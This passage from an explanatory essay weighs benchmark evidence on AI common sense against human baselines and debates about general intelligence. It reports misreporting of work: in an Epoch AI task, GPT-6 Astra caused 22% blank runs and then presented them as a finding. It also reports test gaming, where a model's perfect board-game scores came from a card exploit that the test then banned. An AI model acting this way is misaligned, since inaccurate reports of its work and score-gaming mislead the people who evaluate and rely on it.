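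- In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adapted to them better than the 184 people did.

People had at most three seconds for each move in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5 could reason before it chose. The result shows that GPT-5 can outplay people who have to choose quickly. People might do better with a minute for each move.

Other recent tests reveal weaknesses. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy had a profession. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

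| What the players know | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | "Herbs", which suits both |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | "Spade", since the gardener can't know about the chef |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Time", which suits nobody in particular |

Both players also know which of these situations they are in. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best choice nearly every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. They often treated information they had as if their partner had it too. Rocca and colleagues judged the models by what a rational player should choose, so these results don't show how pairs of people would have done.

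Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine leading models on a picture task and an animation task. In the picture task, the player must follow instructions from someone who can't see all the objects. When the models answered without reasoning, they ignored the other person's view in 78% of trials, as children tend to, though reasoning helped several of them. In the animation task, the models saw too little intention in moving triangles that adults usually describe as chasing or coaxing each other. No model resembled typical adults on both tasks.

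A model may score above people on one of these tests and below them on another because tests with the same name are solved in different ways. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one classic task to a general ability to detect divergence rather than one specific to minds. That ability could be enough for Sally's marble, where a belief differs from a fact, but not for interpreting a triangle's movements. *CogToM* (2026), which has more than 8,000 questions of 46 types, also found that even leading models such as GPT-5.1 did much better on some types than on others.

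### Which people to compare with

Whether a model is above the human level depends on which people set that level and on whether testers use their average score or their majority vote. Strimling et al. and Nguyen et al. instead report the share of people a model beats, which is more informative than a single baseline.

How carefully people answer matters most when the claim is about careless mistakes. Rapidata's hurried participants did much worse on the car-wash question than CORE-100's raters did on similar problems, though the raters' answers had helped to select those problems. A company that wants to replace hurried workers should compare a model with them, but someone who claims that a model understands everyday life better than people should compare it with people who have time to think and a reason to try.

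Superhuman general intelligence requires beating the best people, a much higher standard than ARC Prize's, which is the median person. The best person at common sense is hard to identify, because careful people get most easy questions right and their results on the rest may depend on luck or faulty questions. SimpleBench's nine participants are too few to identify that person. Even Strimling's 555 participants may not be enough, since each rated only 50 scenarios and whoever came closest to the average might not do so again.

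Culture matters most for social questions. All of Strimling's participants lived in the United States, as did nearly all of Nguyen's. About 62% of Nguyen's participants had at least a four-year college degree. A model that predicts these participants' opinions well could still give bad advice about a job interview in Lagos or a family dinner in Seoul, so predicting American manners better than Americans do doesn't show that a model has better common sense than people in general.

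But a model can know less about everyday life than the locals wherever it is tested and still know more about everyday life around the world than any one person. Models already have this advantage, but comparing them with one culture at a time hides it. On Global PIQA, some of the best models averaged over 90% on questions about local life in 141 languages and dialects. An ordinary native speaker would probably do better in many of those languages, because the questions are meant to be easy for them, but no one can read all 141.

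## Whether common sense leads to superhuman general intelligence

Getting from better-than-human common sense to superhuman general intelligence takes a further argument. People commonly make three:

- Common sense is AI-complete, so a machine that masters it can do everything else that takes intelligence.
- No machine can surpass people in general without common sense.
- Test scores have climbed to the human level, so they will climb past it.

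### The argument from AI-completeness

Under Roman Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness, the argument has two premises:

1. A fast procedure can convert any problem that people can solve into everyday questions.
2. A machine answers everyday questions correctly.

If both are true, the machine can solve any problem that people can. But the conversion is difficult for a hard theorem. Someone can break a finished proof into steps so small that each looks obvious, but finding those steps is the hard part, and no set of commonsense questions about spilled food or wet laundry will supply them. People are also a counterexample, since nearly everyone has common sense and hardly anyone can prove a new theorem.

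Most people could learn a good deal of mathematics with enough teaching, as a defender can point out. But that depends on the ability to learn, which the usual definitions of common sense don't mention. A machine could judge everyday situations perfectly and still forget every lesson by the next day.

Even if the argument worked, it would only establish human-level intelligence, because the definition covers problems that people can solve. An argument for superhuman intelligence would need another premise, such as that the machine thinks faster than people or can run as thousands of copies. Such a premise may well be true, but it is unrelated to common sense.

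The record of supposedly AI-complete problems isn't encouraging either. Researchers used to include machine translation among them, but language models now translate well without being able to do everything else. One can say that perfect translation remains unsolved, but then the claim that translation is AI-complete is very hard to test.

### The Metaculus question

Forecasters have used common sense more cautiously, as one sign of general ability among several. In 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced. A single system had to be able to do four things:

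- pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test, such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

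WinoGrande turned out not to be AI-complete, so the other three criteria are needed. UNICORN passed 90% on WinoGrande by early 2021 and was nowhere near general. Jev has also passed 90%, but it can't write a sentence, so it couldn't attempt the Turing test.

These results show that WinoGrande isn't AI-complete. They leave open whether common sense itself is AI-complete, because a model can do well on WinoGrande without having a person's grasp of everyday situations.

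### Theorems before everyday questions

The claim that superhuman general intelligence requires common sense is partly true by definition, because everyday reasoning is itself a large group of cognitive tasks. A more interesting claim is that expert work also depends on common sense. If so, a machine should become reliable at everyday reasoning before it outperforms experts.

In mathematics it happened the other way round. By November 2026, an OpenAI system had proved a famous result about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

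OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra together with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, and the newsletter Latent Space reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. But the same model couldn't tell that two more books would fit on a shelf of leaning ones.

This order of events shows that a machine can do original mathematics before it has reliable common sense, but not that it can do so with no common sense at all. The leading models of 2026 answer most everyday questions correctly, and mathematicians make silly mistakes too. Chess programs are a better example of machines surpassing people without any common sense, though only at chess.

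Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to machines that lack common sense. The statement of a theorem contains or implies everything that matters to the proof, and a computer can check the result. In most jobs, part of the work is noticing what nobody has mentioned, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine without common sense could work in an unfamiliar office or kitchen.

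### Doing the work of Epoch AI's staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the standards they apply to one another. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

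*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that looks very much like a failure of common sense. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A sensible researcher who got that many blank answers would first check whether the experiment was faulty.

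In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. That is a design failure, and many people with excellent common sense would do no better. The overall score therefore depends on both everyday judgement and professional skill, and a low score doesn't show which was missing.

A 65% score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

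The result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), Epoch tested those two models and four others, and none met its standard for employees. But the test has some of the same bias as benchmarks built from models' failures, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

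Passing such tests wouldn't settle the matter either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three other benchmarks of digital work and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They concluded that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. Someone still has to decide which task needs doing, and that ability is close to what Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque mean by common sense.

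### Learning an unfamiliar board game

If models could learn from their mistakes as a new employee does, they might not need the right knowledge in advance. Epoch tests this ability with Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and nearly all of it takes place on cards, so being poor at interpreting images isn't much of a disadvantage.

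In the test described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. Each game would take an experienced person two to four hours. The first eight games are for learning. The model's score is its better result from the last two, out of 21 objectives that it has to discover for itself.

To measure learning, Epoch also runs the model with only two games, both scored:

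learning gain = best score after eight practice games − best score without practice

If a model completes nine objectives after practice and six without it, its learning gain is three.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results and found little sign of learning. This was partly due to fatigue, a game mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left.

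| | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The models rushed towards objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were tiring them out. They also kept choosing similar decks when they could have used the practice games to try others. Even a guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide that helped more.

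This changed within months. GPT-6 Astra did better on average than the median person, and Epoch AI reported in October that it had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid much of what the test was meant to measure. Astra still beat the median person without it.

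Models also got better at learning from practice, which is different from getting a high score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning gain of five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou later found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games (*AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*).

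The comparison with people is rough. Thirteen people, recruited through the benchmark makers' networks, completed the experiment. Because people can't forget the game and start again, Epoch compared their last two games with their first two. The participants knew that the first two wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger than it was.

Even so, the results weaken the claim that models can't adapt to an unfamiliar task. It is still uncertain how far the ability extends. The game has a complete rulebook, a fixed set of legal moves and no penalty for losing a practice game badly, whereas a new employee gets no rulebook that covers everything and may lose the company a customer by making a mistake.

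### Extending the line past the human level

Test scores measured in percentages must level off because they cannot exceed 100%. This limits forecasts of superhuman ability, which often start from rising scores. For example, a straight line from GPT-4o's SimpleBench score in 2024 to Claude Fable 5.1's in 2026 passes 100% in 2027.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it has no upper limit. It combines many benchmarks, so a model's score can keep rising after individual benchmarks are saturated. The first four scores below come from Epoch AI's list of record-holders, and the last comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

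| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 166 |

From March 2023 to June 2024 the record rose by about three points a year. Extending that trend to September 2026 would have given a forecast of about 137, which is 29 points too low. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even its lowest plausible value, 120.8, would have raised the forecast only to about 146. Models that reason at length arrived in late 2024, so the earlier trend didn't reflect them.

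Extrapolation can therefore badly underestimate progress. Anyone who had projected the flat learning results from Earthborne Rangers in July forward to October would have made the same kind of mistake. Extrapolation can also overestimate progress, because a trend that sped up when developers found a new method can slow down once they have used up its benefits.

The index also doesn't show when a model surpasses people, because it compares models with one another. A higher total doesn't mean that a model has improved at everything. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. A model could gain ten points overall without getting better at noticing that shelved books can stand upright, unless benchmarks for this carry some weight in the total.

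Abilities are harder to measure in the most advanced models. METR, which evaluates such models, found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly while becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). So there is good reason to expect further progress, but much less reason to trust a predicted date for models to surpass the best people at common sense.

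### Two per cent for common sense

Another way to test for general intelligence is to list the abilities it consists of and measure each one. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test has ten parts, each worth 10%:

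- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Common sense is one of five subjects under general knowledge, alongside science, social science, history and culture. It accounts for only 2% of the total, so a system that failed it completely could still score 98%. This weight somewhat understates its importance, because reasoning about other people's beliefs is scored under on-the-spot reasoning, and understanding a picture often takes everyday knowledge. Still, the scoring counts common sense as one ability among many, not as an AI-complete problem.

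GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both got zero for storing long-term memories. Adding up the parts can understate how much such a gap matters. A person who couldn't remember anything from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, however good their mathematics. If the parts were multiplied instead, a zero in any of them would reduce the total to zero. Addition makes sense when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and multiplication when every ability is indispensable, but real work lies somewhere in between.

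GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57% score is well out of date. The gains from practice in Earthborne Rangers suggest that note-taking can now make up for some of the missing memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues would distinguish this from remembering without notes.

### ARC-AGI and its human baseline

The ARC-AGI tests take almost the opposite approach. They are designed to avoid testing knowledge and to measure how well the solver handles unfamiliar problems. The first two versions consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, and just as efficiently.

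*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* shows that the published human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 reflects how the puzzles were selected, not how often people solve them. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle if at least two of them solved at least part of it. Other figures for human performance are much lower.

| Human score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 100% | At least two people solved part of every puzzle |
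| 75% | Average success on a larger set, mostly easier puzzles |
| 60% | An average on ARC Prize's website, with no indication of which puzzles it covers |
| 53% or lower | Average success on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems |

The last figure is based on an average of 4.8 people solving each of those 120 puzzles, which is 53% of nine people or 48% of ten. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, so it was level with the average participant or slightly ahead, although it appeared to be barely halfway to the human level.

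People may have done so badly because some puzzles have several defensible answers, or because the puzzles are hard. Participants also earned $5 for each puzzle they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to skip difficult ones. Most of the puzzles were probably just hard, since Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which would be very unlikely if half of them required guessing which answer the makers had in mind.

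ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's standard test, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored at most 62.7%. When ARC Prize instead used OpenAI's software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed it when it became too long, the score rose to 99.9%. With the same software and reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7%, so memory management affected the score far more than how long the model reasoned.

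The human baseline is clearer this time. About 500 members of the public played the games, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of moves among those who finished it. Leaving out people who gave up makes the baseline stricter than a typical player's performance. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few moves, but it now accepts that GPT-6 Astra has passed them on this measure.

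It still doesn't call the model AGI. The games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said from the start that a top score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The result is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules. But the games require very little everyday knowledge, so they don't test whether the model knows, for example, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

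### Disagreement about what is still missing

Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The case for this view is that one system can now prove theorems, write software, learn new games and answer questions about almost any subject, and no individual person can do all of that.

The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. When he asked it for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month, it examined 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter for equipment salespeople. It compiled the first issues from the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick writes that he would have been impressed if a team of business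 students had produced the plan.

Mollick also asked Claude to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into a website that would be fun to use. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. The next was a children's game about ringing bells. Claude fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model or his own instructions.

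Mollick's definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, which are where common sense matters most. Someone can reasonably call Fable 5.2 nearly general by this standard and far from general by ARC Prize's. Both standards are well below superhuman general intelligence.

Others expect more training to supply whatever is missing. Their best evidence is how quickly models have overcome apparent limits, as in the game Earthborne Rangers. When models were still failing at it, Epoch AI thought training aimed at such games would probably help. But better play from targeted training wouldn't answer LeCun's objection that developers can never train models for every uncommon situation.

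Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and, more recently, Ilya Sutskever think that human-level AI will require new methods. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked in universities, and they answered before the advances of 2026. "Current approaches" can also mean anything from predicting text to the reasoning methods that were only months old at the time.

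Researchers can doubt that scale will lead to AGI and still expect AGI to come. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found in 2022. Such a large shift in one year makes the forecast a poor guide to dates, but it does show that the pace of progress had surprised researchers.

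The speed-up after 2024 partly supports both camps. It came largely from teaching models to reason, so larger models trained in the old way weren't enough. But the new method built on language models, whereas LeCun had wanted to replace them. It is still unclear whether closing the next gap will require another addition or a replacement, and depth perception and unfamiliar workplaces are good areas to study to find out.

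LeCun also objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is specialised and looks general only because people don't notice the problems they can't solve. The uneven scores of current models support the practical side of this objection, since GPT-6 Astra can score far above people in one area and below them in another. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

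For someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, a list of what it does reliably is more useful than a verdict on whether it is general. But the list goes out of date if the model can learn new jobs by practising them. Epoch AI points out that this kind of learning would also make a model harder to check for dangerous abilities, because it might acquire them after its release.
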